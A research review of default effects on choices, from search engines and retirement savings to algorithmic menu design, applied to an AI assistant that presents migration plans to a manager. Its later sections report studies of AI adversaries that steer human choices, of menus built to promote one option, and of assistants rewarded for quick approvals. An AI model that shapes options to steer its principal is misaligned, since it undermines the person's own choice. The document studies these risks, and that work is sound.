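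Among Google users who accepted $10 for the trial, the gap between their overall quality ratings of the two search engines, on a five-point scale, also shrank by about a third. When the researchers asked a sample of those who had stayed with Bing why, allowing more than one reason, 66% said that it was better than they had expected and 57% that they had got used to it. Those who gave the first reason had underestimated Bing, while some who gave the second may only have formed a new habit. Allcott and colleagues found that this distinction hardly affects their predictions about market shares, but it matters to an assistant trying to learn what its principal wants, because a trial can create a preference that seems to have been there already.

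Inattention explains why even more people stayed with Bing when the researchers switched the default and left it. Bing's share settled at 40% in that group, 18 points higher than after the two-week trial. The comparison isn't exact, because 81% of people accepted the two-day offer and fewer accepted the two-week one. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was 46% after two months with the switched default and 35% after the two-week trial. This 11-point gap probably understates the effect of inattention, because the two-day offer also attracted people who were more attached to Google, and they had to use Bing for only two days, which gave them less time to change their minds.

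Participants' explanations fit the larger figure. Of those who still had Bing after the default switch, 42% said they had forgotten to change it back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it. Forty-two per cent of a 40% share is about 17 points. Participants made around 11 searches a day, so they were reminded of the setting far more often than a saver who never looks at a default pension contribution. The researchers fitted their model to all the groups and estimated that switching costs were negligible and that 34% of people never pay attention to the setting.

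The same model predicts that making Chrome users choose a search engine when they first install the browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points but leave the average person worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. The model also predicts that starting everyone on Bing and making them choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave people about as well off as they are now.

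So an assistant that asks for an active choice solves only part of the problem. If the manager has to pick between a familiar migration method and one she has never used, her choice will depend on what she believes about each, and she may be wrong about the unfamiliar one. Preselecting the unfamiliar method would get more people to use it, but if she left it selected, the assistant couldn't tell whether she agreed. Starting with a default and asking again later can work for settings that are easy to reverse, such as how often the assistant reports its progress. It won't help with the migration itself, because she can't undo eight hours of downtime if she later realizes she would have preferred two.

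## Savings records and trials on preselected answers

Payroll records show what people do about a preselected answer over months and years, with their own money at stake. Most of this research concerns the 401(k) plan, a retirement account that an American employer runs for its staff. Each employee chooses what percentage of every pay cheque the employer moves into the account and which funds to invest it in. Many employers add a match, such as 50 cents for each dollar the employee contributes, up to 6% of pay. Traditionally, new employees contributed nothing until they signed up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a contribution rate and in a fund it picks, and they can change either or opt out.

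### Enrolling new employees automatically

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a health services firm with about 30,000 employees that began automatically enrolling new hires, but not existing employees, in its savings plan in April 1998. Unless the new hires objected, 3% of their pay went into a money market fund, a very safe investment that holds no shares. People hired earlier received the same employer match, which allowed a comparison of the two groups. The firm also dropped a one-year wait before new employees could join the plan, but Madrian and Shea found that this made no real difference to participation among eligible employees.

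Among employees who had been at the firm for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37% without automatic enrolment and 86% with it. Some accounts compare the 86% with 49%, the rate among people hired in the year before automatic enrolment began, who had been at the firm longer when Madrian and Shea counted them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) note in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* that nearly two thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had stayed in the plan without changing their contribution rate or fund.

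Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *For Better or for Worse*, followed the same firm for 27 months after the change. Here is how much its employees were contributing:

| Contribution | 3–5 months, opt-in | 3–5 months, automatic | 24–26 months, opt-in | 24–26 months, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 13.5% | 47.3% | 12.1% |
| Less than 3% of pay | 3.0% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
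| Exactly 3% | 3.6% | 71.8% | 5.3% | 41.4% |
| More than 3% | 24.5% | 13.6% | 43.6% | 45.0% |

In the first few months, the 3% default raised the number of employees saving something by about 55 in every hundred. But about 11 in every hundred apparently saved less than they would have without it, because they would have chosen a rate above 3%. Two years later, the share saving more than 3% was about the same with and without the default, so most of that group had moved up. Those still at 3% were largely people who would otherwise have saved nothing.

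Few employees would have chosen the default fund themselves, but after three to five months, 77% of those enrolled automatically had all their savings in it, compared with 0.7% of those hired earlier. After two years, the figures were 44% and 2%. Madrian and Shea attribute the clustering in the default fund partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

### More savers, but little more saving

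Choi and colleagues also had records from an office equipment company with a 2% default and a food company with a 3% default. With automatic enrolment, participation was above 85% at all three firms. Without it, participation was between 26% and 43% after six months and between 57% and 69% after three years. The gap narrowed mainly because people who had to sign up for themselves gradually did.

Before the change, the most common contribution rate at all three firms was 6%, the point at which the employer stopped matching. With a 2% default, one employee who saves 2% instead of 6% cancels out the gain from two who save 2% instead of nothing. At the office equipment company, the default held down some employees' saving for years. Among employees who had been there for about three and a half to four years, 44% of those hired under automatic enrolment were saving more than 2%, compared with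 53% of those hired earlier.

Choi and colleagues could compare account balances at the office equipment and health services firms, where the two effects roughly cancelled out and average balances stayed about the same. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of automatic enrolment, because the employees hired earlier had invested during a stock market boom. Contribution rates don't have that problem, and they rose modestly. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), who review the research in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, put the rise at 0.4% of pay after 47 months at the office equipment company and 0.5% after 26 months at the health services firm.

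Balances rose substantially among the employees who had been saving least, which the averages don't show. Before automatic enrolment, the employee at the 25th percentile of balances as a share of pay had a balance of zero. After nearly two years of automatic enrolment, the employee at that percentile had 4.3% of a year's pay at the office equipment company and 7.3% at the health services firm. Near the top of the distribution, balances were about the same or slightly lower.

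### A default that most people rejected

People may also leave a default that is too far from what they want. Beshears and colleagues studied a British firm that automatically enrolled new employees at 12% of pay. The firm matched only contributions above 12%, up to 18%, so employees had to exceed the default to get any match. After a year, 25% of employees were still contributing 12%. In six comparable results from earlier research, all with a 3% default, between 33% and 71% had stayed at the default.

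The same employees were much less likely to reject the default investment. Two thirds of them kept it for the whole year, but 73% of those who kept it had changed their contribution rate, so they were evidently able to change a setting when they wanted to. Beshears and colleagues suggest that people had some idea of how much they could afford to save but little idea of how to invest it. The default investment may also have suited many of them.

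Employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than their contribution rate would have predicted. Low earners who changed their rate moved further from 12% than high earners did, which suggests that 12% suited low earners no better than high earners, and if anything worse. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low-paid employees found it harder to make an active decision, for example because they procrastinated or knew less about finance. The firm had no group hired without automatic enrolment, so the study can't show what employees would have saved without the default.

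Within a more ordinary range of contribution rates, the exact default strongly affects how much employees save. One American employer raised its default from 3% to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. Among employees who had been there for 15 to 24 months, the share saving 3% fell from 28% under the old default to 4% under the new one, and the share saving 6% rose from 24% to 49%.

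### Putting a price on opting out

Economists often describe inertia as a cost. An employee keeps the default if changing it is worth less to her than the trouble, so her behaviour gives a clue to how much trouble it is. Suppose she earns $40,000 and her employer pays 50 cents for every dollar she saves, up to 6% of pay. She gives up $1,200 a year by saving nothing. If she could easily have signed up, this suggests that she would have needed at least $1,200 to bother. Calculations like this produced estimates of $1,000 to $3,000.

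In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) arrives at about $250. He used records from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel, and fitted a model in which people plan their saving over a lifetime. An employee in this model who saves nothing this year can save more next year, so waiting costs her much less than $1,200. In the records in Choukhmane's 2019 draft, the median total contribution of people who had to sign up for themselves caught up over three years with that of people enrolled automatically.

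The $250 is the value that makes the model's employees behave like real ones, not a fee that anyone pays. It combines paperwork, attention and the effort of working out what to do. Much the same behaviour can imply $2,000 in one model and $250 in another, which is a reason to be careful with either number. People can also lose more than $250 by keeping a default they dislike.

Choukhmane also found that people later save less to compensate. Britain introduced automatic enrolment in stages, starting with the largest employers, so for a few years some people moved from a firm that had to enrol them to one that didn't. He compared them with people who joined the same firm in the same year from an employer not yet covered by the policy. Those previously enrolled were about 13 percentage points less likely to join their new employer's plan, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay. This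 counts against the hope that people learn to save from being automatically enrolled. The estimate is imprecise even with 107,795 job changers, and the 95% interval for the difference in contributions runs from about 0.06% to 0.64% of pay.

Another of his results bears on why people keep defaults. At 86 American firms, raising the default from one positive rate to a higher one slightly lowered participation. If people felt any drop below the default as a loss, a higher default should make saving nothing more painful. His finding is what we would expect if people keep defaults because opting out takes effort. The further the default is from the rate someone wants, the more likely she is to make that effort, and once she does, she may as well leave the plan if she prefers to save nothing.

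### How 49 points becomes 0.6%

Automatic enrolment raised participation at Madrian and Shea's firm by 49 percentage points. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine plans and estimated that the policy raises saving by 0.6% of income in the long run. These results are compatible because the first measures how many employees participate at one point in time, while the second measures how much money stays in the retirement system.

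Much of the difference is arithmetic. If 49 more employees in every hundred save 3% of their pay, average saving rises by about 1.5% of pay. At Madrian and Shea's firm, the rise in the first 15 months was 1.1%, because some people who would have saved more stayed at 3%. By 26 months it was 0.5%, because many of the employees who had to sign up had done so.

People also change jobs and take money out. Beshears and colleagues' 2024 summary shows how the estimate falls at four large employers as the calculation takes in more of what happens:

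| What the calculation includes | Gain from automatic enrolment |
|---|---|
| Only the first year at the company, projected forward | 2.2% of pay |
| The first five years | 1.8% of pay |
| Employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving early | 1.5% of pay |
| Withdrawals when people leave | 0.6% of pay |

Withdrawals account for more than half of the fall. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2023) explain these withdrawals in *Do Automatic Savings Policies Actually Increase Savings?*, an earlier draft of the nine-plan study. Employees cashed out almost half of their balances when they left their employer, and American law lets employers close accounts worth less than $1,000 and pay out the money. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, which are the most likely to be cashed out. Among people with the same balance, those enrolled automatically were about as likely to take the money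 as anyone else.

To compare someone who left after a year with someone who stayed for five, the researchers worked out how much each person would have built up at a constant 5% return, after any withdrawals. They then calculated the steady contribution rate that would have produced the same amount without withdrawals. The 0.6% is the difference in that rate between people hired shortly before and shortly after each policy began.

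Choi and colleagues also studied automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution rate every year, usually by 1% of pay, unless she objects. The long-run gain in savings was only 0.3% of income. Earlier studies had reported that about 85% of people accepted escalation when it was the default, but researchers could mostly see only whether people had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues found that contributions rose on that date for only 40% of people, and more people opted out later.

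A small gain in retirement savings is not necessarily a failure, since someone between jobs may need the money more then than at 70. But the 0.6% is calculated without subtracting new borrowing. In Britain, small employers started automatic enrolment on randomly assigned dates, and Beshears and colleagues report that each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt.

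### A lottery for defaults in Afghanistan

Company records show that defaults hold but say little about why. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, designed a randomised trial to find out. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which gave 949 of its employees a savings account on their phones. By lottery, half of them started with 5% of their salary going into the account each month and half with nothing. A separate draw decided whether Roshan would match their savings at 0%, 25% or 50%. Everyone could choose any rate up to 10%. These were the shares contributing after two months:

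| Employer's match | Default of 0% | Default of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

Overall, the 5% default raised participation by 40 percentage points. Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that, without the default, Roshan would have needed a match of about 50% to raise participation as much, but only about 25% to raise the average contribution as much. People who signed up for themselves usually chose the maximum of 10%, twice what people left at the default contributed. As with the American plans, the default had a larger effect on how many people saved than on how much was saved.

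The effect is hard to explain as deference to a recommendation, because employees knew that the researchers had drawn their starting rate at random. In a survey at the end, 75% said they believed the draw for matches was random, 14% did not and 11% were unsure. Only 6 of the 472 people who started at zero chose 5%, which would be strange if they had taken 5% as the employer's advice. When the researchers asked 428 employees why they had or hadn't changed their rate, none mentioned the employer. A default can therefore have a large effect without endorsement, though endorsement may still strengthen defaults elsewhere.

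Employees could easily change their rate by telling the human resources department in person, by phone, by email or by text message. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that practical obstacles explain little of the effect. That is probably right, though not everyone knew the procedure. In a survey midway through the study, just over 70% of respondents knew they could change their rate by phoning.

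Forgetfulness doesn't seem to explain much either. By the end of February almost nobody was still changing their rate, so the researchers began sending employees text messages with their current rate and the number to call to change it. Six of the 224 people who got one changed their rate that day or the next. Phone surveys about employees' finances had even less effect, with 3 changes among 441 people.

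Offering a conversation clearly led more people to change their contribution rate than the reminders did. Someone from human resources called a random half of the employees and offered to go through the account with them, including how much they would end up with at different rates. Of the 469 people in this group, 54 (11.5%) changed their rate, and almost all of them raised it. Among those who had the conversation, about half of the 95 people who asked for help with the calculations changed their rate, compared with 7 of the 200 who didn't ask. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on the random offer, because people who were already thinking of changing their rate had more reason to ask for help.

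Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that many people stayed put because working out a better rate was hard and they kept postponing it. People who put more weight on immediate costs and rewards in a test with real money were more likely to keep the default. That likelihood differed by 9 percentage points between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles on the test. This fits the explanation, although the test alone accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who stayed. Choukhmane points out that the trial didn't directly test loss aversion. Nearly nine in ten people stayed where they were even after the conversation.

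After six months the researchers ended the matches and asked every employee to decide whether to continue. Among people who had started at zero with no match, only 1 in 161 had signed up in the first two pay periods. When asked directly, 34% of those still taking part said yes, so their earlier inaction had been a very poor guide to their answer. Records from a large American employer show a similar pattern. After it stopped requiring new employees to choose a savings rate and let them sign up when they liked, participation in the third month was 28 percentage points lower. It took two and a half years to reach the level that the requirement had produced in three months.

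The original default still influenced the final decision. Half of the employees who had started at 5% chose to continue, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero. The 5% group was also more likely to say that they could afford to save. This seems at odds with Choukhmane's finding that people save less in their next job, but in Afghanistan, Roshan asked everyone about an account they already had. Choukhmane's job changers had to sign up with a new employer on their own initiative, and they already had some savings from the last one.

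### The average effect and publication bias

Default effects also show up in choices about shopping, organ donation and green electricity. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). The effects varied widely. They were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people could take the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

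A standard way to turn this measure, *d*, into shares of choices is

ln(odds ratio) = *d* × π / √3.

If people are evenly split between two options and the default shifts choices equally in either direction, an effect of 0.68 means that 65% choose an option when it is the default and 35% choose it when the other option is. By the same formula, the difference between 37% and 86% at Madrian and Shea's firm is an effect of about 1.3, and the difference between 28% and 68% in the Afghan trial is an effect of about 0.9.

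Averages like these can be too high if journals mostly publish successful experiments. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published *The effectiveness of nudging*, which covered more than 200 studies of nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or incentives, so defaults are one kind. They found an average effect of 0.43 and some signs of this publication bias. Maier and colleagues disputed the result later that year in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the data by combining several statistical models of how unsuccessful results go missing, and the average fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

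A default with an effect of 0.04 would move a choice from 49% to 51%, but that figure averages defaults with reminders, labels and many other kinds of nudge. Maier and colleagues also gave an adjusted estimate for changes to the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults among other techniques. That estimate was 0.12, which would move a choice from 47% to 53%, but its interval of 0 to 0.43 is too wide to settle much.

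The savings evidence doesn't depend on this dispute. Publication bias inflates an average when many small studies produce noisy results and only those that happen to find large effects get published. In the Afghan trial the effect was 40 points with a standard error of 3, so luck can't have produced it. In Beshears and colleagues' review, every field study of automatic enrolment that measured participation within a year found a rise of at least 26 points. Researchers may have studied unusually successful policies, though. Choi and colleagues found some of theirs by looking for sudden jumps in the number of employees at one contribution rate, and they acknowledge that this method would miss policies with weaker effects.

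Publication bias is a more serious worry for small experiments with online forms, where preselecting a box may change only a few people's answers, or none. But these experiments more closely resemble an AI assistant asking a question.

### From a payroll to a single question

When the assistant tells the manager that it will start the ten-day migration at noon unless she replies, it is doing much the same as an employer with automatic enrolment. If it shows her a form with the ten-day plan already ticked and waits for her to press a button, she at least has to look at it. Beshears and colleagues' review includes two studies in which people were filling in a form, one of Italian psychologists choosing pension contributions on a website and one of people making imaginary choices in a laboratory. Dividing the change in the average choice by the change in the default gives a rough comparison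 with automatic enrolment:

| Setting | Change in default | Change in average choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrian and Shea's firm, first 15 months | 0% to 3% | 1.1 points | 37% |
| Afghan trial, after two months | 0% to 5% | 1.8 points | 35% |
| Italian website | 10% to 20% | 1.5 points | 15% |
| Laboratory experiment | 3% to 15% | 1.9 points | 16% |

The default seems to have had less than half as much effect on people who were already considering the question. Part of the gap may arise because the two forms moved the default much further, to rates that many people would reject anyway. Still, a psychologist who had gone to the website to set her contribution was already making the choice, unlike an employee who never opened the letter about her pension. The assistant should expect a stronger effect when the default applies unless the manager responds than when the manager has to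 submit the form.

Some of the savings evidence applies fairly directly here. The Afghan employees' answers are a good reason not to take the manager's silence for agreement. A second message saying that she can still change the plan probably won't help much if she hasn't worked out how each plan would affect her customers. She is also likely to treat parts of the same message differently. She may quickly reject a default of eight hours offline because she knows what her customers will tolerate, but leave a preselected backup format alone because she has no opinion about it. Changing the offline time wouldn't show that she agreed with the backup format.

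The $250 figure doesn't apply to the manager's choice. It reflects the trouble of rethinking a savings plan, while the manager may only have to compare three rows of a table. It also depends on savers being able to make up later for saving too little at first, and the manager can't make up for a poor choice once the migration has run.

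## Algorithms and AI systems that choose the options

An employer usually sets one default contribution rate for everyone it hires, but an AI assistant can compare thousands of possible menus and write a new one for each person and question. Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find a menu that produces a particular choice. A few experiments have let an algorithm or AI system change the options people had, though none was designed to look for decoy or compromise effects.

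### Searching for a menu that promotes one option

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, ask which options from a pool would best achieve a goal when added to a small existing menu. One goal, promotion, is to make a target the favourite among the original options for as many people as possible. Another, agreement, is to make people's chances of choosing each original option as similar as possible.

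Whether promotion is possible depends on how people choose. In the multinomial logit model, each option has a fixed utility *u*, and a person's chance of choosing it is proportional to e^*u*. This model obeys IIA, so adding options cannot change which of the original options a person likes best. Tomlinson and Benson also study three models in which adding options can change this. In the context-dependent random utility model, each option on the menu raises or lowers the utility of the others. In nested logit, people choose a category and then an option within it. In elimination by aspects, they repeatedly pick a feature they want and discard every option that lacks it.

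Promotion is NP-hard in all three of these models, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. An invented example, modeled on one of the proofs, shows why. A person is choosing between a target with a utility of 1, a rival W with 10 and a rival Y with −10. The pool contains four options that nobody would choose, with strengths of 2, 3, 7 and 9. Adding one of them raises the target's utility by that option's strength and Y's by twice as much.

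| Strengths added | Target | W | Y | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | −10 | W |
| 2 and 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 | Target and W tie |
| 3 and 7 | 11 | 10 | 10 | Target |
| 2 and 9 | 12 | 10 | 12 | Target and Y tie |
| 3 and 9 | 13 | 10 | 14 | Y |

The target wins only if the added strengths total exactly 10. Finding numbers on a long list that add up to a given total is known to be hard, so promotion is at least as hard.

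Promotion is easy in the context-dependent model if there are only two original options and each addition affects everyone in the same way. The solution is to add every option that helps the target more than its rival. An assistant with one principal and two main plans meets both conditions.

Promotion is also easy in nested logit if everyone sorts the options into the same categories, because adding options similar to the rival splits the rival's share. For example, adding a red bus could put the car ahead of the blue bus. An assistant could likewise promote the ten-day plan by adding a near-copy of the one-day plan, without using a decoy or violating regularity.

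Tomlinson and Benson find their hardness results encouraging because they show that the best possible manipulation is difficult to compute, but this difficulty offers little protection when the problem is as small as the manager's. If the assistant starts with two of its twelve plans, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to add some or none of the other ten, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

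Approximate methods also work well on larger problems. Tomlinson and Benson fitted the context-dependent model to 97,009 insurance purchases involving 24 policies. For each pair of policies, they tried to make the less popular one the favourite by adding other policies to the menu. The model predicted that this was possible for 252 of the 276 pairs. Adding whichever policy helped most at each step failed for 37% of those 252 pairs, but their algorithm found a solution for nearly all of them while checking far fewer combinations than an exhaustive search would.

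Nobody showed these menus to customers, so the successes are only predictions from the model. The customers in the data also chose which policies to view. If people who viewed a particular policy had unusual tastes, the effect of those tastes could appear in the model as an effect of the policy.

Choosing which options to add to maximize agreement is NP-hard even in the multinomial logit model, with just two people who feel the same about every possible addition. Agreement can also be a misleading goal. Suppose a manager has an 80% chance of choosing a fast plan and a 20% chance of choosing a slow one, while a colleague's chances are 40% and 60%. The differences add up to 80 percentage points. If a new plan is added that each would choose half the time, the manager's chances of choosing the fast and slow plans fall to 40% and 10%, and the colleague's fall to 20% and 30%. The differences now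 add up to 40 points, although neither person has changed their mind about the fast and slow plans.

In a similar example using data on commuting in San Francisco, the algorithm added cycling and walking to the options to bring city and suburban residents closer together on driving alone and public transport. The model predicted that both groups would then drive less and use public transport less.

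### Learning how people respond

An algorithm with enough records of what people do can steer them without a theory of choice. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people playing simple games. They then trained another AI system, the adversary, to steer that network towards a goal, and tested the adversary on new players.

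| Game | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, some of which pay a cent | Which squares paid on each round | Players chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | When the rare shapes appeared | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random |
| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | The adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |

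In the game with squares, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward the target more often. It placed the other square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so players seldom saw them. In simulations against the network that imitated people, this adversary, which was trained on human data, steered 76% of choices to the target, while one trained against a standard learning algorithm steered only 58%.

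The 157 players of this game had no reason to prefer either square at the start, so the 70% doesn't show that an adversary can overcome a settled preference. The options also stayed the same throughout. A company with records of millions of menus and answers could still train an assistant in a similar way, perhaps without meaning to, by rewarding it for getting quick approvals. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to equalise the two partners' earnings in the investment game, and it narrowed the gap.

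Predictions about people can also help them choose well. *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023) models people who have limited attention and look for more information only when it seems worth the effort. In this approach, a nudge changes how much effort it takes to consider something. The same researchers introduced the approach in *Optimal nudging* (2020).

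They tested the model with a game in which people choose a basket of prizes. Players know how many points each type of prize is worth, but they have to pay to see how many of that type a basket contains. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, later gave the game to language models and reported the human results for comparison. These were people's average earnings after paying for information:

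| Help offered | Average points |
|---|---|
| No default | 161 |
| A default basket | 175 |
| No suggestion | 171 |
| A basket suggested before choosing | 172 |
| A basket suggested after choosing | 171 |
| Six numbers shown, all picked at random | 163 |
| Six numbers shown, three random and three extreme | 170 |
| Six numbers shown, three random and three picked by the model | 174 |

Picking baskets at random would earn 150 points. The default helped more than the suggestions did, probably because it was a better basket on average. A simple rule set the default to the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what they were worth, whereas the basket suggested at the start was random. The attention model directly determined what people saw only in the last condition, where it picked three numbers that would help them most.

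The rule behind the default works well for people with typical priorities. Suppose one basket holds 3 of prize A and 9 of prize B, and another holds 6 of A and 4 of B. The first has more prizes, so it is the default. If each prize is worth 15 points, it is also the better basket, by 180 points to 150. But if each A is worth 28 points and each B only 2, the default is worth 102 points and the other basket 176.

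A plan that suits most companies could be just as poor a default for a manager whose customers never use the database at weekends. Showing her the most useful facts, such as when each plan would take the records offline, would leave more of the decision to her. But an assistant would need some idea of her priorities to know which facts were most useful, whereas everyone in the game was told what each prize was worth.

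### Narrowing the choices in a wildfire game

An assistant that reduces twelve plans to three may help the manager if the other nine are bad. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this kind of help with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. Players tried to save as much as possible of a forest laid out as a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, they chose one burning square to put out, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring squares.

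An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning square. The researchers rescaled its scores so that the best square got 1 and the worst 0, and let players choose only squares with scores close enough to the best. A square *a* was available if

score(*a*) + *W* ≥ 1 − *ε*.

The margin *ε* controls how much choice the player has. At 1 every burning square is available, and at 0 the player can usually choose only the square the AI scores highest. *W* is a small random boost added to the score of every square except the best. For example, if three squares score 1, 0.95 and 0.88 and the margin is 0.1, the first two are always available. The third is available only if the boost is at least 0.02, which happens about 5% of the time.

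Because of the random boost, similar margins give similar average performance, so an algorithm can find a good margin without testing every value. It tries the midpoints of a few ranges, discards the ranges that do badly, and divides the rest into smaller ones.

At the best margin, around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than when people could choose any square, and 2.31% higher than the AI's when it played alone. The reward is a penalty for each square that burns, so these percentages are roughly reductions in losses. For every 100 squares people lost on their own, the AI would have lost about 72, and people choosing from its shortlist about 70.

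So most of the improvement came from the AI's greater skill at the game, since the shortlist kept players from making moves the AI scored poorly. Straitouri and colleagues leave open what determines how much people add to the AI's performance. Players must sometimes have spotted a better move than the one the AI scored highest, because choosing among equally good squares would have done no better than following the AI. This may be because the AI's scores were least reliable when they were close together, which was when players were left to choose.

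The advantage over the AI may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers tested dozens of margins and highlighted the best. But several margins beat the AI, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). The researchers also point out that the best margin can't do worse than either the person or the AI alone, because the range of margins includes giving players every option and giving them almost none.

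Everyone playing the game had the same goal, and the AI's scores measured progress towards it. The manager's assistant has no exact measure of what she wants. If it scored plans only on speed, with one day scoring 1 and thirty days 0, the four-day plan would get 0.90 and the ten-day plan 0.69. A margin of 0.15 would remove the ten-day plan before she could say that she cared more about time offline.

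The experiment also didn't test whether the shortlist influenced which of its squares people chose. Players could still see the squares they couldn't choose, in faded colours. Simonson's results with calculator batteries show that an unavailable option can affect a choice, but nobody has checked whether the faded squares did.

### Adding an option the person had not considered

An assistant may also know of a plan the manager hasn't thought of. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, studied 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were each deciding between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Most participants talked to one or more AI avatars that looked and sounded like themselves thirty years older. Each avatar described the life that had followed from one of the options.

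For one group, a language model also generated a third option based on the participant's goals and values. Someone torn between medicine and engineering who wanted to teach might meet a future self who had become a professor of bioengineering. Afterwards, 20.0% of this group preferred the new option. In the control group, which had only thought the decision over, 2.7% preferred something other than their original two options.

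Those percentages are 8 people out of 40 and 1 out of 37. The true uptake in the group of 40 could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 36%. The reported *p*-value of 0.019 matches a one-sided test on these numbers, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03, so the difference is probably real. But a difference is to be expected, since people in the control group had to come up with a new option themselves.

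The avatars' persuasiveness may account for some of the uptake, since the researchers designed them to describe the best realistic version of each path. Among people who met avatars for only their two original options, 34% changed their preference, compared with 11% of the control group. Presenting the third option only in writing might have had a much smaller effect.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) kept the options fixed while an AI tried to steer people through conversation, so any steering came from what the AI said. To isolate the effect of a menu, researchers would need to keep the conversation the same and change the options.

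A new option can also change how people see the original ones. Becoming a bioengineering professor combines parts of both careers, so it might appeal partly as a compromise. It could also make medicine look better than engineering, or the reverse, to someone who wants neither to teach nor to do research. Poonsiriwong and colleagues didn't test for these effects. They could have done so by comparing how many people chose each original option with and without the third, using a much larger group and new options whose positions they controlled.

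### Missing errors after answering a question

Even a well-written menu can make people less careful about what the AI does next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. Half got the assistant's recommendations straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options that listed a benefit and a drawback.

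Every participant completed three tasks. In two of them, the recommendation broke one of the requirements. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say that they wanted to install it themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock that they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by comparing them with the recommendation.

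| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in a flawed recommendation | 38% | 30% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions were more likely to accept recommendations, whether correct or flawed. The gap between their acceptance of correct and flawed recommendations was 24 percentage points, about the same as the 22 points in the other group. This suggests that the questions made people more willing to accept recommendations without making them much worse at telling good ones from bad ones. The difference between the groups in how often people named the error was not statistically significant.

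The questions also made the recommendations more suitable, so the extra acceptance wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants who answered them got what they had asked for on those two points, while the assistant picked preferences at random for everyone else. Someone who wanted to install the lock themselves and got an installer had a good reason to ask for changes. The better fit could also explain part of the difference in reading time, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that being asked questions makes people feel understood and therefore less inclined to check.

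People who answered questions named the error in 23% of cases when it was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, and in 37% when it was in the part that no question had covered. They accepted 60% of flawed recommendations in the first case and 43% in the second. The part without a question reflected a random preference, so people may have read it more critically because it was more likely to contain something they didn't want.

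The manager could easily make the same kind of mistake. She might tell the assistant that the records must be online on the last day of the month. When it then asks whether she prefers a short migration or less time offline, she might choose less time offline. If it schedules the two hours offline for the last day of the month, she may approve the plan because it reflects the answer she just gave.

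### When an AI screens the options

The way options are presented can sway an AI system that chooses them for somebody else. Cherep, Maes and Singh gave the basket game to eight language models released between 2023 and early 2025. People chose the default basket in 51% of games when nothing marked it as the default and in 88% when it was preselected. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the preselected basket essentially every time.

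This did the models no harm, because the default was usually a good basket, and they earned at least as much as people when it was offered. Suggestions were a bigger problem. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. GPT-4o matched people's earnings of 171 points without a suggestion, but with one it earned less than 160, while people earned 172.

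*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study of 17 models, most of them newer. The researchers had AI agents choose between pairs of products in an online shop. They varied the products' prices, ratings and order, and added labels such as "This product is a best seller!" Such labels changed people's chance of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points. Agents were often three to ten times as sensitive as people to these influences.

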